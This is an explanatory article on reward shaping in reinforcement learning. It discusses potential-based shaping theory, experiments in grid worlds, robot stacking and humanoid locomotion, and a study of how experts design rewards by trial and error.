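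Even a perfect potential can fail if it does not suit the agent's starting action values. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) gave an agent the optimal value function, V*, as its potential in a 25-by-25 grid with a reward only at the goal. When all the action values started at 1, or all at −1, learning had not converged after 100,000 training steps. When they started at 0, the agent learned quickly but took much longer to settle, because the best action in each state had a shaped reward of zero and so tied with actions the agent had never tried. Shifting the starting values by 0.01, which made them slightly pessimistic about the best actions, broke the ties.

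Müller and Kudenko show that when all action values start at the same number, Q_init, the first update raises an action's value only if its shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ)Q_init. If γ = 0.99 and the values start at 1, the threshold is 0.01, and even the best moves fall short of it. If the values start at −1, the threshold is −0.01, and some slightly bad moves exceed it.

Their remedy adds the same constant to the potential of every state except those that end an episode. This preserves the ranking of those states but shifts the shaping rewards up or down together to suit the starting values. The designer has to know those values and the usual task reward. Because the potential must be zero at the end of the episode, the last move also removes the whole constant at once, which can draw the agent toward any ending or drive it away from all of them, including the goal.

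With a positive potential, a small improvement can earn a negative shaping reward, because the discount takes away more than the improvement adds. At γ = 0.99 and a potential of 100, the agent has to gain more than 1.01 in potential in one move before the shaping reward becomes positive. Müller and Kudenko show that no continuous potential avoids this problem for all small moves. With a negative potential, a small move away from the goal can earn a positive shaping reward, as with the bicycle that earned points for riding 2 meters away from its target.

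### When shaping provably saves data

Ng and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping is safe, but they did not prove that it speeds up learning. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) set out to prove when prior knowledge reduces the amount of experience an agent needs. They start by observing that, in the worst case, even the best general-purpose exploration has to visit every state at least once. To do better, an agent needs some information about where the reward is.

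In their analysis, this information is an estimate Ṽ(s) of each state's optimal value, together with a number β, at least 1, such that

V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s) for every state s

The estimate of a state's value may be wrong, but multiplying it by β gives an upper bound on the true value. UCBVI is an algorithm that explores by adding a bonus to the value of actions it has seldom tried. A modified version, UCBVI-Shaped, makes the bonus smaller where the estimate is low and caps each state's learned value at that upper bound.

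The ceiling lets the agent rule out parts of the environment without exploring them. Suppose the best action in some state is worth 10, and another action earns nothing immediately and leads to a state with an estimated value of 6. If β is 1.5, that state can be worth at most 9. After a limited number of tries, the agent stops choosing the action and never needs to explore states it can reach only that way. If β is 2, the ceiling is 12, and the agent has to explore further to learn that the action is inferior.

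Gupta and colleagues measure performance by *regret*, the total return that the agent loses during training by not following the best policy from the start. Over T episodes, the main term in their bound on regret grows with

√(N × T)

where N is the number of states that the estimate fails to rule out. For ordinary UCBVI, N is the number of all states. The cost of ruling out the others grows only with the logarithm of T. In a long training run, the number of episodes needed to bring the average regret below a given level is therefore roughly proportional to N. If the agent starts in the middle of a maze and the estimate rules out the half without the goal, the bound on the number of episodes falls by about half.

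Shaped learning needs less data when the estimate is accurate enough to exclude many states. Simulations by Gupta and colleagues support this. The shaped algorithm did much better than plain UCBVI in a maze where two corridors led away from the start and only one led toward the goal. It gained far less in a maze with a single corridor, since there was no wrong half to exclude. Less accurate estimates did little harm in an open grid until they became very poor, but they slowed learning considerably in corridors, where only a few paths lead to the goal.

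Gupta and colleagues made these estimates by taking the optimal value function of each maze and multiplying each state's value by a random factor within the range that β allowed, rather than by relying on a designer's judgment. The simulations therefore measure how much good knowledge of the task helps once somebody has it. The program still needs an estimate of the value function, but the designer does not have to know β in advance, because the program can try several values of β during training and favor the ones that work.

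Designers usually shape rewards by adding a term of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). UCBVI-Shaped instead uses the estimate to change the exploration bonus and the ceiling, so this proof does not guarantee that adding such a term to another algorithm would save the same amount of data.

### A brick turned upside down

For most real tasks, designers have no known solution from which to take an estimate, so they pick something measurable that should rise during a successful attempt. Accounts differ on how often they then put this measure into the potential-based form. Parr writes in slides that after the 1999 paper "everybody changed how they do shaping," while Gupta and colleagues write that practitioners rarely use the potential-based form and mostly craft rewards by hand.

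In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. The agent made no progress when it was rewarded only for stacking the bricks. They then added rewards for stages of the task. In the versions they report, a time step with the fingers around the brick earned 0.125, one with the brick at least 3 centimeters above the table earned 0.25, and one with the bricks stacked earned 1.

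The researchers added rewards that each described another part of the solution. With only the reward for lifting, the agent learned to grasp, but slowly. Adding the reward for reaching made this much faster, but the agent still did not learn to stack. It solved the whole task only after the researchers also added rewards that rose smoothly as the fingers neared the brick and as the held brick neared its place on the other one.

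Popov and colleagues ran into several failures while designing these components. In one, the agent learned a grip that was no use for stacking. In another, it held the brick instead of stacking it, because the reward for grasping stopped before the reward for stacking began. With the final values, holding the brick earns 0.25 per step and a finished stack earns 1, so stacking is better if enough time remains. But an agent that has never completed a stack has only experienced losing reward when it lets go.

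In the best-known failure, the agent turned the brick over instead of lifting it. According to DeepMind's 2020 post *Specification gaming: the flip side of AI ingenuity*, the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which is on top when the brick is upside down. Krakovna added a correction in the comments on the LessWrong version, writing that the agent received a fixed reward once the bottom face was more than 3 centimeters up, not a reward proportional to its height. In the original paper, Popov and colleagues attribute the flip to a grasping reward "calculated with the wrong reference point on the brick" and do not mention the bottom face.

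The correction explains why the agent only flipped the brick. Placing it upside down on top of the other brick would have raised the bottom face further, but it would have been harder and earned the same grasping reward.

The mistake is easy to make because the height of the bottom face is a sensible measure if the brick stays upright. Popov and colleagues note that a brick 3 centimeters above the table must be in the robot's grip. That is true if the height is measured at a suitable reference point, but not at the bottom face, because turning the brick over also raises that face. The designer had to foresee this movement, which no one stacking bricks by hand would think of. DeepMind suggests also requiring the top face to be above the bottom one and the bottom face to line up with the other brick, but concedes that a designer could easily miss one of these conditions.

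With a potential-based version of the reward, turning the brick over would have raised the potential once, instead of earning reward for as long as the brick stayed that way. The theorem guarantees that stacking would have remained the optimal policy. But an overturned brick would still have counted as progress, so the agent could have spent much of its early training turning bricks over.

Popov and colleagues found that they could omit shaping rewards if they supplied knowledge of the task in another way. They started each episode at a random point along a successful attempt, so the agent sometimes began with the brick already in its grip or nearly in place. With only the reward for stacking, every agent learned the task within 1 million steps of experience. Learning from ordinary starting positions with the full set of shaping rewards took up to 10 million. The successful attempts came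 from a controller they had already trained, and they suggest that a human demonstrator could supply them instead. With this method, the designer doesn't have to write a formula for progress but does need a person or controller that can already do the task.

The reward also depends on what the robot can measure, so a designer who knows exactly what counts as progress may still be unable to reward it. In the simulation, the program had access to the exact positions of both bricks. Popov and colleagues point out that a real robot would need extra instruments to find them.

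### What a survey of the methods can establish

The survey by Ibrahim and colleagues covers 55 papers on reward design and shaping and lists seven common pitfalls. It concludes that many of the methods rely heavily on domain knowledge, tuning and time. The cases above are consistent with this conclusion. Popov and colleagues had to divide the task into stages and then find out which combinations of rewards worked, and Gupta and colleagues had to supply an estimate for every state.

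However, the survey compiles other researchers' results and collects no data on designers, so it can't show how much an expert needs to know to write a good reward, how long the work takes, or how often the result is wrong. It also leaves out some of the knowledge that went into the results it reports. For instance, its summary of UCBVI-Shaped describes the improvement in the mazes but does not mention that the estimates came from the mazes' own optimal value functions. A reader might take the improvement as evidence about the kind of shaping that a designer could write before solving the task.

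The theorem by Ng and colleagues guarantees that any bounded potential that is zero wherever an episode ends will keep the optimal policy. The designer needs care and knowledge of the task to make the potential useful. Ibrahim and colleagues also write in their survey that a designer must choose the potential carefully to keep the optimal policy, which misplaces the difficulty. A designer who took this warning literally might find that the final policy was still optimal and conclude from that alone that the potential was good.

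## When safe shaping still misleads the learner: navigation with a limited view

Ng and colleagues' theorem concerns how policies rank by return, whether or not an agent ever finds the best one. As Bahrpeyma notes, it does not describe how an agent behaves during a training run of limited length. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents with two potential-based rewards that met the theorem's conditions almost exactly. Only one sped up learning, and both led agents into danger more often early in training.

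### A grid with lava

The study used two tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In both, the agent starts in one corner of a seven-by-seven grid and has 324 steps to reach the opposite corner. A straight barrier with a single opening separates the two corners, in a new place each episode. The barrier is a wall in SimpleCrossing and lava in LavaCrossing, where stepping into it ends the episode with no reward. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 minus a deduction for time, or about 0.94 after 20 steps.

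The agent sees only a 7×7 or 5×5 square of cells, which moves and turns with it. It has no memory, so it chooses each action from its current view alone. The program that computes the shaping reward uses the whole map, so the reward is based partly on information the agent can't see.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared two potentials:

straight-line: Φ(s) = −(straight-line distance to the goal) / (the same distance from the start)

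shortest-path: Φ(s) = −(moves on the shortest open route to the goal) / (the same number from the start)

Both equal −1 at the start and rise toward 0 near the goal. Both are set to 0 at the goal and in lava, because the theorem requires a value of 0 wherever an episode ends.

The potentials disagree when the opening is behind the agent. Suppose lava fills the fourth row except for an opening in the second column, and the agent has walked to the third row, fifth column. It is about halfway to the goal in a straight line, but the open route is still 12 moves, the same as from the start. A move back toward the opening earns about −0.06 under the straight-line potential and +0.09 under the shortest-path potential.

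The agents learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm. Each condition had ten runs of 3 million steps, and the researchers registered their main comparisons before starting. In the table, "average success" is the success rate averaged over all of training, so faster learning raises it. A run "never learned" if its final success rate was below 10 percent.

| Task and view | Shaping | Average success | Final success | Runs that never learned | Early episodes ending in lava |
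|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7×7 | None | 56% | 76% | 1 | 23% |
| Lava, 7×7 | Straight-line | 45% | 61% | 3 | 53% |
| Lava, 7×7 | Shortest-path | 84% | 93% | 0 | 29% |
| Lava, 5×5 | None | 44% | 71% | 2 | 19% |
| Lava, 5×5 | Straight-line | 45% | 71% | 1 | 58% |
| Lava, 5×5 | Shortest-path | 79% | 89% | 0 | 43% |
| Wall, 5×5 | None | 94% | 96% | 0 | – |
| Wall, 5×5 | Straight-line | 82% | 93% | 0 | – |
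| Wall, 5×5 | Shortest-path | 65% | 68% | 3 | – |

In the lava task, the shortest-path potential clearly helped with the small view. With the large view, its advantage over no shaping barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.0499). The straight-line potential made no detectable difference with either view. Without shaping, agents with the large view mostly failed by running out of time, and in 88 percent of those episodes they had not crossed the lava line. They needed help finding the opening, and only the shortest-path potential accounts for where the opening is.

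In the wall task, agents with the large view already averaged 89 percent without shaping, which left little room for improvement, and neither potential changed that average much. With the small view, the straight-line potential made learning slower than it was without shaping.

In a control condition without the potential-based form, Khabibullaev and Dandekar rewarded agents for every reduction in straight-line distance to the goal but did not penalize increases, as in the first bicycle experiments. No agent learned either task in any of the 20 runs. With this bonus, an agent can collect a discounted total of about 2 by moving back and forth between two neighboring cells, which is comparable to the return for reaching the goal.

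### Why stepping into lava pays

The early deaths follow from the requirement that the potential be zero wherever an episode ends. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential is −0.5. If the agent steps into lava, the potential jumps to 0, and the shaping reward is

0.99 × 0 − (−0.5) = +0.5

The best possible step toward the goal earns only about 0.12, because it covers about an eighth of the distance from the start.

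Over a complete episode the advantage disappears. Every episode starts at a potential of −1 and ends at 0, so the discounted shaping rewards add up to 1 whether the agent ends in lava or at the goal. The agent that reaches the goal also gets the task reward, so walking into lava is never optimal. But the agent that reaches the goal receives its shaping reward in small amounts along the way, while the agent that steps into lava receives all of its remaining shaping reward at once.

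PPO is sensitive to this difference in timing. It trains one network to choose actions and another, the *critic*, to estimate the value of each state. When an action turns out better than the critic's estimate, PPO makes that action more likely. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's agents used a method from *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015), which gives less weight to later errors in the critic's estimates. Each step of delay multiplies an error's weight by γλ, where λ is a second number between 0 and 1. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used a γ of 0.99 and a λ of 0.95, so the factor was about 0.94, and errors more than about 17 steps away counted for little.

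An agent at the halfway point can either step into lava, for a reward of 0.5, or stay where it is indefinitely, for a reward of 0.005 per step (explained below). With the ordinary discount factor, the rewards for staying add up to 0.005/(1 − 0.99) = 0.5, the same as for the lava. But when the critic is untrained and predicts zero everywhere, PPO's steeper weighting reduces that total to 0.005/(1 − 0.94), or about 0.08. An agent that has not yet found the goal therefore has a reason to prefer the lava.

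An accurate critic removes this incentive. Once its estimate at the halfway point includes the remaining 0.5 of shaping reward, receiving that 0.5 in the lava no longer counts as an unexpected gain. Schulman and colleagues show more generally that λ distorts learning only while the critic is inaccurate. If the critic's estimate equals the true value minus the potential, PPO's calculation gives the same result with or without shaping.

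With a limited view, however, the critic may never become that accurate. Two cells with potentials of −0.9 and −0.3 can look identical to the agent, and a critic that receives only the view has to give both the same estimate. Khabibullaev and Dandekar asked whether shaping, by supplying missing information, would help more when the view is smaller, but they found no clear effect of view size on its benefit.

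The death rates match the prediction. In the first 500,000 steps, the straight-line potential more than doubled the share of episodes ending in lava. The shortest-path potential raised it less, although both give the same reward for stepping into lava at the halfway point of their respective scales. One likely reason is that the shortest-path potential leads agents to the opening, while the straight-line potential can keep them beside the lava.

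A designer can't solve the problem by giving lava a lower potential than the goal. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues had already encountered this problem in *Reward Machines* (2020), where an agent delivers coffee in an office and fails if it breaks a decoration. Their potentials gave the agent a reward of 0.9 or 1.0 for breaking one, and the researchers noted that the theorem did not let them treat good and bad endings differently.

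Khabibullaev and Dandekar instead tried lowering the potential of the cells next to the lava by 0.12, to discourage agents from going near it. This did not improve learning, and 56 percent of early episodes still ended in lava. The agent loses 0.12 when it approaches the lava but regains the 0.12 if it steps in, so stepping into the lava at the halfway point now gives 0.62. The opening is in the same line as the lava, so the penalty also applies to cells the agent has to pass through.

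### A reward for standing still

The 0.005 for staying at the halfway point comes from the discount factor, like the 10 points per step that the bicycle earned for standing still. An agent that turns on the spot or bumps into a wall receives (1 − γ) × (−Φ(s)), which is 0.01 at the start and 0.005 halfway, so it earns more for idling far from the goal than near it.

The optimal policy stays the same, but without discounting, an agent can earn more by idling than by reaching the goal. Idling at the starting distance for all 324 steps collects 3.24 points, while a quick trip to the goal earns about 2 points including the task reward. In the three runs that never learned the wall task with the shortest-path potential, the agents went around in loops until time ran out. Episodes that timed out earned between 2.51 and 2.77 points, and successful episodes earned between 2.11 and 2.14.

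This made the reward for standing still a plausible cause of the failures, and the researchers tested this explanation by adding a constant to the potential.

### Adding a constant to the potential

Suppose the designer adds a constant c to the potential everywhere except at the goal and in lava, where the potential must stay zero. The shaping reward is lower by c(1 − γ) on every ordinary step and by c on the step that ends the episode. This lowers the discounted return of every completed episode by the same amount, c, so the ranking of policies is unchanged apart from a small effect of the time limit.

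With c = 1, the shortest-path potential rises from 0 at the start to almost 1 beside the goal. The table shows the effect on the shaping reward when the route from the start is 12 moves long.

| Step | Original potential | With 1 added |
|---|---|---|
| Into lava, halfway to the goal | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Forward along the route, halfway | +0.088 | +0.078 |
| Standing still, halfway | +0.005 | −0.005 |
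| Last move into the goal | +0.083 | −0.917 |

The constant turns the reward for lava into a penalty and makes the reward for standing still slightly negative. But it also lowers the reward for moving into the goal by 0.917. An agent that arrives after 20 steps gets a task reward of 0.94, so its total reward for that move is only about 0.03. If it takes more than 30 steps, as agents usually do early in training, the total is negative.

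Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried this potential in the wall task with the small view, where some agents had looped. Two of the ten runs still never learned, and loops were about as common as before. Episodes that ran out of time now received less shaping reward than successful ones, so the reward for standing still can't be the whole explanation. They suggested that the critic could not learn the potential from the small view, or that the automatic rescaling of rewards during training interfered, but they tested neither idea. They also did not try the constant in the lava task, so we don't know whether it would have reduced the deaths.

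The experiment builds on the constant that Müller and Kudenko proposed in 2025. They add b/(γ − 1) to the potential to shift every ordinary reward by b. Because γ is close to 1, even a small shift requires a large constant, which causes a large jump in reward when the episode ends.

In one of their grid experiments, the task reward was −1 per step, the initial values were 0 and γ was 0.95. Their formula gives b = 1, which cancels the task reward on ordinary steps. The corresponding constant is −20, so the agent receives about 20 points whenever an episode ends, even if it ends because time ran out. Some agents quickly learned to reach the goal. Others kept returning to a place where an earlier episode had run out of time, and did not learn the task before training ended.

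Müller and Kudenko found a similar pattern in Cart Pole, a standard task where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and the episode ends when the pole tips too far. A positive b gives the agent a large reward for that ending, and agents trained with a positive b scored close to zero. Agents with b at or below zero learned faster than those without shaping. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to build up speed to climb a hill, the task reward is again −1 per step. There b = 1 worked best, and the agents did not get stuck on bad endings.

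The same adjustment is riskier when a designer applies it directly to the reward. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) showed in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* that adding a constant to every reward is equivalent to changing the initial values. A negative constant encourages exploration, and a positive one makes the agent stick to what it knows. Müller and Kudenko point out that this equivalence leaves out the correction at the end of an episode, and that the constant can change the optimal policy without it.

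A safer choice of constant takes the goal reward into account. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) keep the potential positive but no higher than 0.9, and the goal is always worth 1, so the last move earns at least 0.1. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's task, the goal reward shrinks with time, so the same cap would not have protected slow agents.

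Another option is to drop the requirement that the potential be zero at the end of an episode. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) argues that this requirement weakens guidance. If only the goal gives a task reward, every episode that misses the goal has the same return, whether the agent almost reached it or never left the start. The method drops the requirement to speed up learning, although this may change the optimal policy.

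### A running robot and a trading game

Small grids might exaggerate these problems, or the benefits of shaping. In 2023, Jeon, Heim and colleagues tested shaping on a simulated humanoid robot that had to run at a commanded speed (*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*). They added rewards for an upright torso, a body height of 0.60 meters and symmetrical legs. One group of agents received these rewards directly at every step, another received them in potential-based form, and a third received none of them. They trained all three groups with PPO.

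The potential-based version learned only marginally faster. Its main advantage was easier tuning, because its results depended much less on the weight given to each reward. When Jeon and colleagues varied the weights from a tenth to ten times their tuned values, the potential-based agents performed about equally well. With large direct rewards, the agents concentrated on posture at the expense of running. A strong reward for staying upright was especially harmful, because a running body naturally leans and sways. The potential-based version was also more consistent. Across ten runs, its variance in final reward was 0.95, compared with 1.91 for the direct version and 2.03 without the added rewards.

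These results do not strictly test the theorem, because Jeon and colleagues left the discount factor out of the shaping term after finding that it made training unstable. They rewarded Φ(s′) − Φ(s) instead, which loses the theorem's guarantee. However, the extra reward this adds, (1 − γ)Φ(s′), is only one hundredth of the direct reward at γ = 0.99, and one tenth at ten times the weight. This may help explain why the weights mattered so little.

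Better knowledge of the task does not guarantee faster learning either. Wong and Campajola (2026), in *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, trained PPO to act as a broker in a trading game with a known mathematical solution, so they could use the optimal value function as the ideal potential. Shaping still gave no reliable improvement across five training runs. In tests, they found that the critic could not reliably rank similar actions.

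The shaping theorem guarantees that the best policy for the shaped task is also best for the original one, but not that the agent will learn it sooner, learn it in the time available, or stay out of the lava while learning. Müller and Kudenko (2026) write that an inaccurate potential only reduces the gain in learning speed and does not risk a worse policy, which is true of the optimal policy but not always of the policy an agent has when training stops. In the wall task with the small view, all ten agents without shaping learned to reach the goal. With the shortest-path potential, which measured the remaining distance correctly, three of the ten were still going in circles after 3 million steps.

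## Thirty experts design a reward for a small grid world

The circling bicycle and the overturned brick are famous because they went wrong in memorable ways, so they are little help in judging how often designers make such mistakes. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people trained in reinforcement learning design a reward for a task small enough for the researchers to compute the best policy. Only 14 of the 30 submitted a reward that still led to the right behavior in the hardest layout.

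Booth and colleagues also surveyed 24 practitioners from two large companies and two American universities, all of whom had designed a reward function in the past year. Twenty-two (92 percent) had refined their latest reward function by trial and error. When an agent's progress stalled, 13 had changed the reward, and 11 had changed the algorithm or its settings. Seven had changed the reward to close a loophole the agent was exploiting.

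### The Hungry Thirsty task

The task, called Hungry Thirsty, is a modified version of a grid world that Singh, Lewis and Barto used in 2009. An agent spends 200 steps in a grid of 4×4 or 6×6 cells with a few internal walls. Food is in one randomly chosen corner and water in another. At each step, the agent can move to a neighboring cell, eat or drink. Eating works only at the food and only if the agent is not thirsty, and it relieves hunger for one step. Drinking works only at the water, and afterward the agent has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

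The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. The best policy is to drink, walk to the food, eat until thirst returns, and walk back to the water. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) reused the task in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* and calculated that the best policy keeps the agent fed for about 96 of the 200 steps when food and water are in neighboring corners of the small grid.

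The designer chooses four numbers, written [a, b, c, d], and the agent receives one of them at each step:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | a | b |
| Not hungry | c | d |

The plain task metric is the reward [0, 0, 1, 1]. The numbers cannot depend on where the agent is, so a designer cannot reward it for approaching the food. The only progress left to reward is quenching its thirst, which the agent must do before it can eat.

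### One hour to train the best agent

The participants were 17 doctoral students, seven advanced undergraduates, five master's students and one postdoctoral researcher from four American research universities. To count as an expert, a person had to have done research on or with reinforcement learning or passed a course that covered it in depth. Some may never have designed a reward for a working system.

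Each session lasted an hour. The participant chose the four rewards, a learning algorithm and its settings, including the discount factor, and then trained an agent. During training, the screen showed how many steps the agent was fed in each episode, its return under the participant's own reward, and a map of where it spent its time. The number of fed steps was the task metric, so participants could see whether a reward was working.

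The experts had to train at least three agents and think aloud as they worked. Five minutes before the end, they submitted their best combination of reward, algorithm and settings. Each received $40, and the ten whose agents scored highest received another $10. The first 12 participants worked with the 6×6 grid. Many struggled, so the researchers gave the other 18 the 4×4 grid.

A reward function is *valid* for a given placement of food and water if its optimal policy is also optimal by the task metric. Booth and colleagues tested this with value iteration instead of training agents, so the result did not depend on how well an agent learned. They computed one policy from the task metric with a discount factor of 0.99 and another from the participant's reward and discount factor. They ran both for 100 episodes and called the reward valid if the two policies kept the agent fed for the same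 number of steps.

| Food and water | Valid, 6×6 grid | Valid, 4×4 grid | Valid, all participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| In neighboring corners | 10 of 12 | 15 of 18 | 83% |
| In opposite corners | 4 of 12 | 10 of 18 | 47% |

In the small grid, the walk between food and water takes 3 steps in the easiest placement and 9 in the hardest. In the large grid, it takes 5 and 16.

The program picked a new placement of food and water each time a participant trained an agent. If all placements were equally likely, someone who trained only three agents had about a 30 percent chance of never seeing food and water in opposite corners. Some participants may therefore have submitted a reward that worked in every placement they saw. Designers outside the laboratory face the same difficulty, since they also test a reward in some situations and rely on it in others.

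Almost all participants (97 percent) shaped the reward, although any of the available algorithms could learn from the plain metric. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and only two people stuck with their first. Half of the participants named a specific error at least once before changing the reward, such as a penalty that discouraged the agent from walking back to the water. Others were closer to guessing. Participant P28 set the reward to −1 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty and to 1 when it was neither, then used "some arbitrary small value" for when it was fed but thirsty.

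### Paid to stay at the water

Booth and colleagues sorted the participants' remarks into themes to find out what led to the invalid rewards. Most participants (83 percent) chose the numbers by ranking the four conditions from best to worst. The researchers call this approach *myopic* because it involves judging each condition by itself and ignoring how the rewards add up over an episode. Only 30 percent of participants mentioned rewards accumulating.

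Participant P25 reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and relief from thirst mattered more than relief from hunger. The resulting reward was [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1]. The ranking looks reasonable, but the agent gets 0.3 for every step on which it is hungry and not thirsty, so it can collect reward forever by standing at the water and drinking.

Whether this is better than eating depends on the distance to the food. Suppose the food is 3 steps from the water. The agent drinks and receives 0.3, then walks to the food for another 3 × 0.3. It eats for ten steps at 1 each, spends one more step fed but thirsty at −0.35, and walks back hungry and thirsty at −1 per step. The total is

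0.3 + 0.9 + 10 − 0.35 − 3 = 7.85

over 18 steps, or about 0.44 per step. If the food is 9 steps away, the total falls to 3.65 over 30 steps, or about 0.12 per step. Staying at the water earns up to 0.3 per step, so the agent should eat in the first case and stay at the water in the second.

This calculation makes two simplifications that both favor going to eat. It assumes that the agent never gets thirsty on the way to the food, although the chance of arriving without thirst is only 73 percent over 3 steps and 39 percent over 9. It also allows ten steps of eating at the full reward, while the average is nine. The table removes both simplifications, so the agent turns back as soon as it gets thirsty. It also includes a second participant, P23, who submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1].

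| Reward | Steps to food | Going to eat, simplified | Going to eat, with thirst on the way | Staying at the water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P25 | 3 | 0.44 | 0.32 | up to 0.3 |
| P25 | 9 | 0.12 | −0.08 | up to 0.3 |
| P23 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.62 | up to 0.5 |
| P23 | 9 | 0.50 | 0.39 | up to 0.5 |

These averages leave out discounting, which slightly favors eating because the meal comes before the unpleasant walk back. With a discount factor of 0.99, the effect is too small to make P25's nine-step trip worthwhile.

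The figures for P23 match the test results of Booth and colleagues, who found this reward valid for neighboring corners but not for opposite ones. For P25, they report that the optimal policy is to drink indefinitely, but they don't specify a placement. The calculation clearly supports this for the long walk, but for the short walk the two policies are almost equally good.

P23 was one of the few participants who thought about how reward accumulates. P23 said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a mistake, because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. Yet the reward function P23 submitted gives 0.5 for exactly that condition.

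Knox and Stone found in 2015 that people without technical training make a similar mistake when they teach an agent through feedback. They judge the agent's current behavior and largely ignore how the feedback adds up. Booth and colleagues conclude that expertise doesn't remove this habit.

### Values in place of rewards

P25's ranking would make more sense as values than as rewards. An agent that has just drunk has better prospects than a thirsty one because it can now eat. But the learning algorithm already works out these prospects from the rewards that follow. If the designer also rewards them at every step, the agent can collect reward for being able to eat without ever eating.

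Potential-based shaping is designed for this kind of knowledge. Suppose the designer kept the plain metric as the task reward and used P25's four numbers as potentials, with a discount factor of 0.99. A hungry agent would then earn a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.3 + 1, or about 1.3, for quenching its thirst. Each further drink would earn 0.99 × 0.3 − 0.3, or −0.003. When thirst returned, the agent would lose about 1.3, so it would gain nothing by staying at the water. If the potential were zero at the end of the episode, shaping would not change the optimal policy.

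The participants could not have done this, because a potential-based term depends on the agent's condition both before and after a move, and they could set only one fixed number for each condition. The study therefore measures how well people design ordinary, unprotected rewards, not how well they would do with a tool that turned their rankings into potentials.

### Overfitting a reward to an algorithm

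A valid reward can still be a poor choice if agents learn slowly from it, and how fast they learn depends on the algorithm as well as the reward. Booth and colleagues call it *reward overfitting* when someone tunes a reward so closely to one learning context that a different reward does better across contexts. A learning context here means an algorithm, its adjustable parameters and the environment, including the discount factor.

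Write M(r, D) for the average task-metric score of agents trained with reward r in the contexts D. A reward r₁ is overfit to a narrow set of contexts D₁ if there is another reward r₂ such that

M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁), but M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D)

where D is the wider range of contexts in which people might use the reward. The definition follows the idea of overfitting in ordinary machine learning, where a model does well on the data used to train it and badly on new data.

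To see how common this is, Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents with 5,196 different rewards. Each reward combined four numbers from a list of nine between −1 and 1, and they left out some combinations that were obviously wrong. They also varied the discount factor γ and the learning rate α, which controls how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates. For each combination of reward and setting, they trained ten agents for 2,000 episodes and counted the training steps on which the agents were fed. This score reflects both how fast an agent learned and how well it performed by the end.

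In a second experiment, the researchers compared the algorithms Q-learning, PPO, DDQN and A2C. DDQN is a form of Q-learning that uses neural networks, and A2C uses a critic, as PPO does. Each agent takes minutes to train, so they used only 107 rewards, all of which came from the participants' sessions and were valid when food and water were close together.

The researchers then ranked the rewards by score within each setting and compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation. The correlation between two settings is 1 if every pair of rewards is in the same order in both, −1 if every pair is in the opposite order, and 0 if as many pairs are in the same order as in the opposite order.

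| Rewards | Settings compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 5,196 | γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 0.07 |
| 5,196 | γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 5,196 | γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 5,196 | α = 0.25 and α = 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 107 | PPO and A2C | 0.25 |
| 107 | PPO and Q-learning | 0.13 |
| 107 | PPO and DDQN | −0.04 |
| 107 | A2C and DDQN | −0.01 |
| 107 | DDQN and Q-learning | −0.06 |
| 107 | A2C and Q-learning | −0.08 |

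A correlation of 0.07 means that the reward that does better at a discount factor of 0.99 also does better at 0.8 in about 54 percent of pairs, barely more than chance.

One example is the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], which penalizes the agent unless it is neither hungry nor thirsty. In 1,000 further runs per setting, agents were not hungry for about 47 steps per episode when the discount factor γ was 0.8, and about 6 when it was 0.99. This may be because the penalties add up to a larger total when γ is higher. An agent that stays hungry forever has a return of −1/(1 − γ), which is −5 when γ is 0.8 and −100 when it is 0.99. Value estimates that start near zero are therefore much too high when γ is 0.99, which keeps the agent exploring for longer.

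The low correlations are harder to interpret because the researchers did not check most of the 5,196 rewards for validity. Under an invalid reward, changing the discount factor can change which policy is optimal, as it did for the agent shuttling back and forth in the corridor. A reward whose rank changes for this reason was wrong for the task in at least one of the two settings, which is a different problem from overfitting. The learning rate does not affect the optimal policy, so the comparison of learning rates avoids this problem, and its correlation was just as low.

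Second, scores from ten runs are noisy, and noise lowers the correlation between two settings even if the same rewards work best in both. Ranking the rewards twice in the same setting would show how large this effect is, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

The largest difference between algorithms gives some idea of how noisy the scores were. With the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], DDQN agents scored 232,055 over 5,000 episodes, or about 46 fed steps per episode. A2C agents scored 107, or about one fed step every 47 episodes. When Booth and colleagues repeated this comparison with 30 new runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The difference was still large and statistically significant, but it had shrunk by almost half. Some shrinkage is normal, since the researchers had picked this reward for its unusually large gap.

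### Why this matters for comparing algorithms

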